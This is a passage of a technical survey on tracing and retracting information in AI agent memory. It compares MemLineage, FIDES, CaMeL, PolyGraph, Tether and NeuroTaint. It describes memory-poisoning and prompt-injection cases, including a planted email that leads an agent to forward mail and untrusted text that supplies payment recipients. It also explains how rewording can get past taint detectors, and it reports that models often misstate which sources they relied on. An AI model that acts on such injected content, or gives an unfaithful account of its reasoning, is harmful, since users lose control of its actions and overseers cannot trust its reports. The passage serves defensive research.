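The operator chooses the threshold τ. A parent whose link is at or below τ has no effect, and an entry with no link above τ counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

- The coarse method gives weight 1 to everything in the retrieved memories or tool output, without estimating influence at all.
- The judge method has a second model score each candidate parent, which costs an extra call per entry. The judge sees at most 20 candidates and only the beginning of each, up to 2,000 characters, so it could miss a claim far down a long web page.
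- The attention method adds up how strongly the model attended to each parent while it wrote. It requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't usually give, and Ouyang and Hou report no results for it.

According to the Untrusted-Path Persistence theorem, if a chain of links leads from an item at level 2 or 3 to some entry, and every link has a weight above τ, then that entry is also at level 2 or 3. The proof goes one link at a time. The untrusted item is among the strong parents of the next entry, so the highest level among those parents is at least 2. That makes the next entry untrusted too, and the same reasoning applies to each later entry in the chain.

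With coarse weights and any threshold τ below 1, every recorded link is strong enough to pass on the label, so the label survives any number of rewrites. If a judge scores the links instead, the label survives only while every score stays above the threshold, which is less likely on long chains. The theorem assumes in both cases that someone recorded the links. An entry with no recorded parents is trusted by default, but an operator can reverse this.

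The software may not record every link that the definition calls for. Its automatic setting takes the most recent list of retrieved items as the parents of the next entry. An item the agent retrieved two steps earlier may still be in its context and influence what it writes, but that item is no longer on the list.

MemLineage keeps untrusted entries, and the agent can still recall them to answer questions, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on them. A retraction could work the same way. The agent could keep the upgrade plan for reference, but the gate would stop it from changing the production servers until someone had checked the compatibility claim.

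In the main experiment, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack tested, while signatures alone stopped one and an undefended agent stopped none. The tests were scripted, with fixed inputs and no live model, so each result is a single pass or fail that is the same on every run. They show that the code applies the rule correctly once it has the links.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models, in which an agent summarized an outside document in one session and chose an action in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither did, but with so few trials their true rates under MemLineage could be as high as 16% and 28%. A third model never took the action, even without a defence.

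### When the label reaches everything

The main objection to logging everything is that the label spreads to entries that have nothing to do with the source. In the library example, only note 1 predates the web page. The page was in the context when the agent wrote notes 2, 3 and 4, the plan and the summary, so the log records it as a parent of all five. Withdrawing the page deletes five of the six entries, although only note 2, the plan and one sentence of the summary should be removed.

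The problem gets worse as the agent works. Everything it writes in the rest of the session has the web page as a parent, and if the next session begins by loading the summary, everything in that session does too. After a few weeks, most memories could descend from most sources. Retracting a source would then delete nearly everything written since the agent first read it, much like rolling the agent back to that date. The agent would lose memories it needs for unrelated questions.

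The problem also arises when a system blocks actions instead of deleting entries. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 cases in which an agent had a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, with both trusted and untrusted text in its context. When a rule labelled the whole context, it blocked all 13 tasks.

If each retraction destroys a month of good work, developers will probably stop retracting things, and the false facts will stay.

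### Reading sources in separate calls

One reply is to accept the rule and change what goes into each context. Two security systems from 2025 do this to protect agents from instructions hidden in documents.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches labels to tool results and can store the results in variables that the main model doesn't see. The main model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it. If the main model opens the variable, its context takes on the variable's label.

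CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues), separates the roles more strictly. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns specific values. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which sources each value came from.

In the library example, an agent built this way could read the web page in one call and the changelog in another. The first call returns the compatibility claim and the licence, and the second returns the licence and the speed gain. If the program stores the two answers about the licence separately, each has its own label, and the one from the changelog remains when the page is withdrawn. A third call receives only notes 1 and 2 and writes the plan, which gets the labels of the config file and the web page. If code then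 assembles the summary from separately labelled sentences, withdrawing the page removes exactly note 2, the plan and the summary's first sentence.

This is the best result the approach can give, and it requires someone to decide in advance what each call needs to see. That is easy for paying a bill but much harder for open-ended research, where the agent often can't tell what to look for until it has read the page. Opening the page in the main context brings the broad label back.

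Using separate calls also leaves open how to handle implicit flows, such as the web page's influence on the decision to open the changelog. CaMeL has a strict mode that extends a condition's label to everything the program does because of that condition, so note 4 would carry the page's label again.

Neither system was designed for long-term memory. According to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so a later session would read the note without its label. They suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage, which stores the labels with the memories.

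### Keeping only the labels of influential sources

The other approach is to leave the context mixed and pass on fewer labels. The method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) looks for a smaller part of the context that would lead the model to much the same output, and gives the output only that part's labels. In an agent setting, it improved in more than 85% of cases on a baseline that asked the model to predict the label.

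This would remove the web page's label from note 4, since the changelog alone is enough to support the speed gain. It could also help with note 3, on the licence. The model would probably write the same note without the web page, so the method can drop that label and keep the changelog's. But the method then records only one support set, so it would wrongly remove note 3 if the developer later withdrew the changelog instead.

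This method's safety also depends on its estimate of influence, because a wrong estimate can make the program drop the wrong label and cause a leak. MemLineage's judge method carries the same risk. Full logging avoids it because the program doesn't estimate influence.

Ouyang and Hou later narrowed the label by tracking the source of each value in an action. In a bank transfer, the recipient and the amount must come from a trusted source such as the bill, whatever other text is in the context. If an untrusted document supplied the recipient, the program replaces it with the one on the bill. In the 13 mixed cases, this let nine legitimate actions through, compared with none under the whole-context label, and still blocked all 13 attacker-supplied values.

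They also tried the method with a live model on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The agent completed five tasks, compared with four when the program simply blocked suspicious transfers, and none of the attacks succeeded. But the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own answer key, and a real deployment would need a reliable source for them. The method also suits payments better than notes because a payment, unlike a sentence in a summary, has a few named fields with known rightful sources.

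Software can still combine full logging with either kind of narrowing by keeping the complete list of parents and storing the estimate of influence separately. A developer can then start with the narrow list and go back to the full one if a leak appears.

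## Asking the model what each claim rests on

A log of everything the model had read lists the web page as a parent of note 4, even though the agent took the speed gain from the changelog. The logging software can't determine which sources in the context the note depends on, but the model that writes the note may be able to. The second approach therefore has the model state the support for each entry in the same call that writes the entry.

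Asking the agent for the plan's basis as it writes the upgrade plan helps because notes 1 and 2, and the reasoning that connects them, are still in its context. The finished plan reads "Upgrade production to version 3" and mentions neither Python nor the web page, so anyone who asks about its basis later has to guess. As Choudhary (2026) writes in *Keep Your Receipts*, "Only the agent that built a graph knows why it built what it built." Running the model again doesn't help much, since it may not return the same plan.

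A statement from the model can also include information that is missing from the logs. The log shows that both the web page (A) and the changelog (B) were in the context when the agent wrote note 3, but not whether either page alone is enough to support the licence. That depends on what the two pages mean, and the model has just read them. If the model named B as sufficient, a developer can test this by removing A and checking whether the model still writes note 3.

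### PolyGraph

Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, cleans up knowledge graphs, in which an agent stores what it has learned as links between named things. The agent builds such a graph in layers:

1. A model extracts claims from documents. A claim together with a document that states it is an assertion.
2. The model merges names that it takes to mean the same thing.
3. Fixed rules derive further links from the claims and merges, without a model.
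4. The model writes a summary of each group of related things.

Each entry a has a receipt, which the model writes in the call that creates the entry:

L(a) = {S₁, ..., Sₘ}

Each Sᵢ is a support set of assertions, as in de Kleer's labels. De Kleer's system computed these sets from recorded inferences, but here the model generates them. The survival rule is the same. If D is the set of withdrawn assertions, a survives exactly when at least one Sᵢ has no member in D. Note 3's receipt would be {{A}, {B}}. PolyGraph keeps at most eight sets per receipt and drops the largest first, which can cause over-deletion but not a leak.

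Once the receipts exist, a retraction needs no more model calls. PolyGraph took between 1 and 21 milliseconds per retraction on a graph of 24,381 entries. Claude Sonnet had built that graph from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of which had actually been retracted. It contained 2,784 claims, 165 merges and 59 summaries, and the rules added 21,373 links. Choudhary tried removing the 61 retracted papers and, separately, removing every assertion that used a relation judged unsound, whichever paper it came from.

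### Testing the receipts

A model might write a plausible but wrong receipt, so Choudhary checked the receipts by re-derivation. An entry is "touched" if its receipt mentions a withdrawn assertion. For each touched entry, the audit shows the model only the surviving evidence and asks five separate times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. With a threshold τ of 0.2, the entry counts as alive if four or five answers are yes (at least 1 − τ), dead if none or one is (at most τ), and undecided if two or three are.

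In one case, the model had merged the names MAPK and ERK, and one of the support sets came from a paper that had not been retracted. All five reruns reproduced the merge, as expected from the receipt. A summary about the gene AIM2 also had an apparently intact support set, but none of the five reruns reproduced the summary, so relying on that receipt would have caused a leak.

The table shows the share of entries on which the receipt and the reruns agreed, with the number of decided entries in brackets. The last two rows show results after changes to the receipt format, which are explained below.

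| Entry and type of receipt | Retracted papers withdrawn | Unsound relation withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68% (19) | 85% (26) |
| Summaries, one flat list | 33% (6) | 36% (22) |
| Summaries, sets for the whole text | 100% (7) | 90% (21) |
| Single sentences of summaries | 100% (61) | 88% (121) |

The audit excluded the links the rules had derived, because their receipts are correct by construction. Every error on the flat summary receipts was a leak.

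Six summaries are too few for a reliable percentage, so Choudhary ran ten more retractions, each of a random 10% of the documents. These gave 238 decided merges and 109 decided summaries. Of the merge receipts, 18% would have caused a leak, compared with 41% of the summary receipts. The summary figure varied from 21% to 70% between retractions, so the real retraction, at two thirds, was near the top of the range. The gap between merges and summaries seems reliable, but two thirds is probably too high as a general estimate of how often summary receipts are wrong.

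The gap also appeared in a graph built from 150 US Supreme Court opinions, where merge receipts were right 80% and 76% of the time and summary receipts 44% and 13%. When Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt the cancer graph, its flat summary receipts leaked in only 8% of cases after papers were retracted, but in 50% after a relation was withdrawn. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the type of withdrawal. Both models come from Anthropic and worked from the same prompts.

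### One receipt per sentence

The flat receipts failed because PolyGraph stored them in one list for the whole summary, even though the prompt asked the model which facts each sentence rested on. The survival rule then treated each set of facts in the list as enough to support the entire summary.

The summary in the library example has one sentence each on the plan, the licence and the speed gain. The table shows the summary's receipt in each format, where C stands for the config file.

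| Receipt format | Receipt for the summary | After the withdrawal of A |
|---|---|---|
| One flat list | {A, C} or {A} or {B} | {B} is intact, so the whole summary stays |
| Sets for the whole text | {A, B, C} | the whole summary goes |
| One receipt per sentence | 1: {A, C}; 2: {A} or {B}; 3: {B} | only sentence 1 goes |

The flat list keeps the false upgrade plan in use because the changelog supports a different sentence.

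Choudhary tried both alternatives on the same groups of entries. When the prompt asked only for sets that support the whole summary, the leaks disappeared. But the model then listed more than one set for 10 of the 59 summaries, down from 46, so almost any withdrawal deletes the summary. With one receipt per sentence, agreement was 100% and 88%, and PolyGraph could keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries by removing only the sentences that had lost their support.

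The new format also roughly doubled the length of Claude Sonnet's summaries, from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 sentences averaging 7 words. Of the new sentences, 548 rest on a single assertion, which makes their receipts easy to get right. A reader may not want a longer summary made up of such short sentences.

The high agreement is also weaker evidence for the alternative support sets than it looks. All 61 decided sentences in the first test were dead, so deleting every touched sentence would also have scored 100%. In the second test, that rule would have been right about 103 of the 121 sentences, compared with 106 for the receipts. Most of the benefit came from knowing which sentences the withdrawal didn't touch.

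Receipts cost little. Choudhary estimates that flat receipts took up 25 of the 62 output tokens in an average merge call and 86 of the 167 in an average summary call. For the whole graph, they took about 18,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's output, and cost about 30 cents at list price. Receipts for 857 separate sentences presumably cost more, but the model still writes them only once.

### Effects on search

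To see how much the errors matter in use, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches on the graph and counted a search as contaminated if any of its first ten results was an entry that the audit had found dead.

| Cleanup | Contaminated searches, papers withdrawn | Contaminated searches, relation withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only claims that no remaining document states | 28.0% | 36.8% |
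| Follow all receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow receipts, but delete every touched summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The second row shows the approach existing graph systems take, which barely helps because most of the contamination is in derived links and summaries. Both policies that use receipts returned at least 99.8% of what a perfect cleanup would have returned. Deleting every affected summary lost almost nothing, since 27 of the 28 that the audit could decide were no longer valid anyway.

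An even simpler policy ignores the alternative support sets and deletes every entry whose receipt mentions anything withdrawn. It reduced contamination to 0.0% and lost up to 1.6 percentage points of recall (the share of valid results returned), so using the alternatives preserved at most that much recall on this graph. The 0.0% is partly a result of the test's design, because the audit looks for dead entries only among those whose receipts mention something withdrawn. If the model had left a withdrawn paper off a receipt, the entry would count as clean under every policy.

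Deleting everything downstream of a source may not always cause so small a loss. PolyGraph's simple policy follows only the links that the model declared, which cover far less than a log of the whole context. The receipt for note 4 would list only the changelog, so the policy would keep the note when A is withdrawn, whereas it would delete the note if it followed a full log.

### Tether

Models can also record simpler dependencies than PolyGraph's. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Dependency-Tethered Memory, or Tether, for agents that publish objects such as software packages and datasets. These agents must verify an object before they publish it, and remembering that it passed earlier saves them from checking it again.

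One of their simulated histories shows how such a memory goes wrong. In the first session, a software library passes verification. It uses a component signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions an advisory that revokes the key but doesn't name the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library, without mentioning the key. The agent's stored record that the library passed was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't refer to the key.

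Tether handles this in three steps:

1. After each session, a model writes memory records from the transcript and a few older records that a search returns. To each passed or failed check it adds a field, derived_from, which lists the exact versions that the result rests on.
2. Before the agent reads a record, code follows these links through the entire memory. If anything behind a pass has failed or has a newer version on record, the code presents the pass as unsettled.
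3. The agent sees only that the result is unsettled, and runs the check again.

As in a truth maintenance system, withdrawing a pass leaves the result unsettled, not failed. Tether recomputes the status at each reading, so the pass becomes valid again if its support is restored. When Wang and colleagues wrote the withdrawals into memory instead, the share of failing objects that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later records sometimes turned an unsettled result back into a pass.

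The main test covered 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object, with OpenAI's GPT-6-luna in every role. With a memory of plain facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that were failing because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and ran 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than an agent that verified everything (4.05). An agent that discarded every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as one with Tether but needed 32% more checks.

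The derived_from field amounts to a single support set, because a result stands only if every listed version does. That suits software components, which all have to work, but it would be wrong for note 3, which needs only one of its two sources. If Tether wrongly withdraws a result for this reason, the mistake requires one more check but loses no information.

Tether's safety depends on which links the model records. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the session that verified the object, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues also had users state dependencies in separate sessions. When those sessions came before the verification, the model recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing objects. When they came afterwards, the model recorded 66% and the agent published 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when every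 link to the failure was recorded, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

A model can also miss the failure itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, left out 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. It published 30% of the failing objects even though it had recorded 93% of the links.

In these tests, the model copied dependencies that the user had stated, for instance in a pasted build log, and didn't have to report on its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not test dependencies that the model has to infer, such as the one between the upgrade plan and note 2.

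### How well models report what they relied on

A model asked what its answer rests on may be unable to say, or may say something untrue. To test this, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four tries without it. The suggestion counted as not influential if the model still gave that answer in at least three of those four tries.

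Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, where guessing scores 0.50. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in only 10% of the cases when it was influential, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. In a memory system, leaving out an influential source can cause a leak.

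These results may not carry over to notes made from web pages and files, because Zhou and colleagues tested the frontier models only on user suggestions and notes in the system prompt. They tested tool outputs on three small open models, which made the opposite error more often. These models named 73% to 98% of the influential tool outputs, but also 34% to 57% of those that had made no difference. Receipts for an agent's research notes might therefore list too many sources more often than too few.

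A model may also cite a source because its wording matches the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had models with 7 billion parameters answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited, and asked again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the untrained baseline model's claims, though the passage it first cited was still available. In one case, a correct answer about who played the Joker in a Batman film cited the plot of a Batman television episode. Training models to give correct answers didn't reduce the problem. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined a model's internal workings and likewise found that its citations relied heavily on simple cues such as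 matching names.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited the citations in 400 memories that two agent memory systems had written from long conversations. The cited passages didn't fully support 42.5% of the memories from one set of conversations and 51.0% from the other. For about 60% of the memories without full support, a search of the earlier conversation found the missing evidence. So the model had failed to cite necessary evidence for at least a quarter of all the memories, and a retraction that relies on the citations could miss them.

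Even so, incomplete citations can work well for deletions. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model infer facts about a person, such as a list of important contacts, from calendars and messages and store them in a memory. After some of the underlying records disappeared, the memory was correct on 9.0% of the affected items if it never withdrew anything, and on 54.7% if it redid an item whenever a cited record changed. That is close to the 58.2% it reached by redoing nearly everything.

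Citations did worse in two cases, missing 16.9% of the outdated items when records changed and 32.4% when the user redefined a term. Most of the misses came from records that became relevant only later. For example, a new meeting can add someone to the list of important contacts, but a citation written before the meeting can't mention it. Citations are therefore better suited to withdrawing a source than to detecting that a new one matters.

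Some evidence also supports self-reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its decisions help another model predict what the first model will do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A self-report can therefore contain information about a model's reasons and still be too unreliable to serve as the only record.

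Training can make the reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, after correcting the final line of each to match what happened when the source was removed. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Explaining the criterion in the prompt, without training, left the smallest Qwen model at 0.51. The training has to cover many kinds of source, because a model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its use of tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

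PolyGraph's merge receipts did better than the frontier models' reports on trivia, though the scores aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that writing a receipt is easier. The model can find enough evidence for a narrow claim by reading, without having to work out what caused its own output.

### Would the model still write it, or do the sources support it?

PolyGraph's audit tests whether the model would still write an entry without the withdrawn evidence, not whether the remaining sources support the entry. Suppose the false claim that version 3 runs on Python 3.8 is common on the web and the model learned it in training. After A is withdrawn, the model might still accept note 2 in all five reruns. The audit would then count the note as alive, although nothing in the agent's sources supports it. Conversely, the changelog fully supports the speed gain, but without the web page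 the model might not write a note about it.

Choudhary calls the first property liveness and the second groundedness. Liveness is the right test for someone who wants the graph the agent would have built without the source. Right-to-erasure laws require groundedness. Groundedness also seems the better test for false facts, since a model is likely to reproduce a popular falsehood from its training.

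A variation of the audit suggests that the models did draw on what they already knew. The usual prompt tells the model that it reached the conclusion earlier. When Choudhary left that out and asked only whether two names meant the same thing, the models accepted more merges. The share of merges that the receipts seemed to delete wrongly rose from 10.5% to 26.3% after papers were retracted, and from 3.8% to 22.2% after a relation was withdrawn. Choudhary attributes this to the models judging by how the names looked and by background knowledge. Using Opus 5.5 as the auditor changed little, but it may well have learned the same things in training.

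People could check groundedness by reading the surviving sources, but Choudhary has not yet done this. Leaving the check to another model is risky, because in tests by Liu and Zhao, three open models accepted between 59% and 90% of the memories that the conversation didn't support. In one unsupported memory, a woman was actively building a sports academy, when she had only said she hoped to start one. About a fifth of the memories lacked support even after the wider search, and many of these probably have no correct receipt.

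The difference also matters for how developers train models to write receipts. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, neither the web page nor the changelog influenced note 3, because the model would have given the same licence if either had been missing. A model trained on that definition would report that note 3 relied on nothing, so its receipt would omit both support sets. A memory system needs the model to name every source that is enough to support the entry, even if removing that source would not have changed what the model wrote.

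## Inferring influence from the text afterwards

A receipt helps only if the model wrote one and named the right sources. Older sessions have no receipts, and models often leave out a source that influenced them. With an ordinary log of what the agent read and wrote, a developer can still infer afterwards which source influenced which entry.

The main advantage of this approach is that the model doesn't have to report which sources it used. It works for any agent whose inputs and outputs were saved, and the developer can repeat the analysis later with a better method. It can also distinguish a source that influenced the output from one that was merely present. In the library example, comparing the texts, or testing whether note 4 would change without the web page (A), could show that the note came from the changelog (B) alone. Inference could therefore avoid much of the over-deletion that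 a full log causes.

### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a security method that infers influence with several tests in turn. It starts from tools whose output an attacker might control, such as web search, and tools that can do damage, such as those that send email or write files. For each sensitive call, meaning a call to a tool that can do damage, it tests whether a suspect source influenced the call. To retract facts from memory, a developer could treat each note the agent writes as a sensitive call.

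NeuroTaint keeps a graph of the agent's tool calls, recording the arguments, session and suspect sources behind each one. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores taint labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text in a later session. NeuroTaint doesn't count retrieval alone as influence. It uses the labels only to choose which sources to test when the agent next makes a sensitive call. Building the graph requires running some code alongside the agent, but nothing from the model.

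Four tests then compare the suspect source with the text of the call, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | Software adds a random string to the tool result and looks for it in the new text | Any rewriting that leaves out the string |
| Common subsequence | Finds the longest run of text that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text; 0.15 or more is a match | Complete rewording or translation |
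| Embedding similarity | Converts both texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares these; 0.60 or more is a match (0.85 for text from memory) | Use of one small detail from a long page, or repeated paraphrase |
| Chunked similarity | Does the same with a few sentences of the source at a time | Rewriting that keeps only a consequence of the fact |

The marker works only if the software can alter the tool result before the agent reads it. Cai and colleagues claim that the marker survives summaries that cut off the end of a long document, but they add it at the end, where such a cut would remove it.

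These tests can miss an ordinary fact's influence after two steps. For example, a web page might state "Version 3 runs on Python 3.8", the agent's note might read "The new release works with our current interpreter", and a later summary might read "Nothing blocks the upgrade".

The marker disappears at the first step, since a model is unlikely to copy a random string into a note. The note shares no words with the sentence on the page, but its meaning is close enough that chunked similarity might still match it. The summary mentions neither Python nor the library, so both similarity tests will probably miss it. The common-subsequence test could match the summary for the wrong reason. If the test counts words, "the" alone makes up a quarter of the summary, well above the threshold, and that word appears on nearly every page the agent read.

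### The counterfactual probe

Some influence can't be detected by comparing texts. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an email announces a policy of forwarding all mail to a certain address. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message there, and nothing in that message resembles the policy email.

For such cases, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual probe to test whether the agent would have acted differently without the source. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", then gives a language model the original and altered histories and has it judge whether the agent would still make the same call. If the model's answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence, along with the model's estimate of its own confidence.

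Cai and colleagues describe the email example as if NeuroTaint queried the agent again, but the prompt they print has the judge only predict the result of a rerun. PolyGraph's re-derivation audit does query the model again, without the evidence.

NeuroTaint also runs the probe only when no content test finds a match. If the plan repeated words from the config file (C), NeuroTaint could link it to that file and never test whether it also depended on the web page. Because the probe starts from a call the agent made, it can't detect that the page led the agent to skip a step, such as checking the official compatibility table.

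### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels this kind of influence, so they built one, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. A suspect source is supposed to influence a sensitive call in only half of them, but many of the others also contain both a source and a call. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini ran each scenario five times, and the majority result counted.

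NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of influences found, was 0.928. FIDES, which treats any path from a suspect source to a sensitive call as influence, scored 0.522.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence, should be flagged** | | | |
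| Planted marker copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Wording reused | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Small part of a long source used | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Decision changed, no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **No influence, should not be flagged** | | | |
| Source and call both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
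| Clean scenario | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Source on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The best evidence for the approach comes from the 140 scenarios in which the source was present but had no influence. FIDES flagged 94 of them and NeuroTaint flagged one. But NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source was merely on the same topic. This is probably the usual case in research, since an agent researching a software library reads many pages about it. The web page and note 4 are both about version 3, so NeuroTaint might well link them. Retracting the page would then delete a true note, as it would with a full log.

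NeuroTaint was worst at detecting influences that had been reworded over several steps, the case that matters most for notes and summaries. It found 83% of them, compared with 74% for FIDES, which doesn't analyse the text.

One reason to treat the overall scores with caution is that the scenario design determined the labels. Two authors reviewed all the templates and some of the runs before comparing the systems, but they don't report checking the labels by rerunning the agent without the source. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of influences found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may block an attack before the sensitive call. TaintBench still counts such a scenario as an influence, so it records a miss when NeuroTaint finds none, even though none occurred.

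The thresholds may also have improved NeuroTaint's results. According to the paper, "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these policies applied to the scenarios without influence, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would have been false.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a setup problem than a limit of the method and accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, although those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than influence.

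It is also unclear how much each test contributes. Cai and colleagues write that removing the probe substantially lowers the share of influences found, but they report no run without it. They give only results by type of evidence and a check that small changes to the thresholds make little difference. NeuroTaint had not been peer reviewed when Wang and colleagues surveyed the field in *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

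In these tests, the analysis takes only about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, after the agent has finished, and a probe uses only 457 tokens on average. The judge is supposed to read the whole history twice, so the histories were probably short. A single MEME episode has about 35,000 tokens, so probing a long session would probably use far more.

### Removing a source and measuring the change

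With access to the model, a developer can measure the effect of removing a source instead of asking a judge to imagine it. This is called context attribution. Its simplest form, leave-one-out, removes one piece of the context at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives essentially this score for AttriBoT, a method from 2025:

score of piece c = log p(Y | whole context) − log p(Y | context without c)

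Here Y is the text the model wrote, and p(Y | ...) is the probability the model assigns to it. The model writes nothing new, so random word choice, which makes reruns hard to compare, doesn't affect the result. If removing the changelog lowered the probability of note 4 from 0.2 to 0.002, the changelog would score log 100, or about 4.6. If removing the web page left the probability at 0.2, the page would score 0, even though it is about the same library. Leave-one-out could therefore avoid the false alarms that similarity tests raise on related pages.

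This method requires one extra run of the model per piece of context for every entry the developer wants to check. AttriBoT reduces this computation by reusing stored intermediate results, testing large blocks of context before their parts, and substituting a smaller model.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the scores from far fewer runs. Its method gives each piece a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), so the piece can fade out gradually. A backward pass through the model, the same calculation used in training, shows how strongly the output responds when any piece starts to fade. The method then fades random combinations of pieces to estimate the remaining, nonlinear effects.

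If those nonlinear effects shrink quickly enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of runs grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and doesn't depend on the length of the context. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in their setting. In experiments, they found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but it isn't clear that this holds for the models that run agents.

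Some attribution methods estimate a source's influence from attention, the weights a model assigns to earlier parts of its context as it writes each word. Adding up these weights for each source takes less computation because it needs no extra runs, but it does need access to the model's internals. The totals also don't establish influence, because a model can attend to a page without the page changing what it writes. Liaw and colleagues instead fade out a piece of the context by masking the attention it receives and then measure the effect, so their method still tests what happens without the piece.

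### Attribution over a long session

Leave-one-out does much worse when other steps come between the source and its effect. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels each agent run with the earlier step that mainly caused a given action. Over 1,349 runs, leave-one-out ranked the labelled step first 53.7% of the time. Combining the figures for the three types of action gives about 92% when the cause came immediately before the action and 30% when it came earlier. A language model helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other explanations.

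They attribute the drop to the steps in between, which offer competing explanations. The agent's own notes probably contribute to it. When the agent writes the upgrade plan, its context contains both the web page and note 2, which repeats the page's claim. If a developer removes only the page, the note still makes the plan likely, so the page scores close to zero. To detect the page's influence, she would have to remove both together, or link the plan to note 2 and then note 2 to the page, though errors can accumulate along such a chain.

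Influence is also hard to infer because the model may already know the answer from training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused* by changing a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in a set of passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, while one that repeated the old value had answered from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

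Leave-one-out distinguished the two kinds of answer poorly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of answers, one of each kind, correctly, was between 0.541 and 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with the passages and with none reached an average of 0.79. Abbas and colleagues still consider that too inaccurate to act on, because the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

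Changing a value seems a good way to check a few important entries. A developer could change 3.8 to 3.7 on the web page and see whether note 2 changes with it. But the edit can affect the answer in other ways. With Qwen2.5-7B, the measured share of answers from memory rose from 4.6% when the new date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In a quarter of the cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B objected that the source looked wrong. The developer also has to change every copy of the value. An early version of the test left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

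### When two sources state the same fact

Removing one source at a time predictably fails on note 3, because the model can take the licence from either the web page or the changelog when the other is missing. Both sources therefore score zero, even though the note depends on at least one of them.

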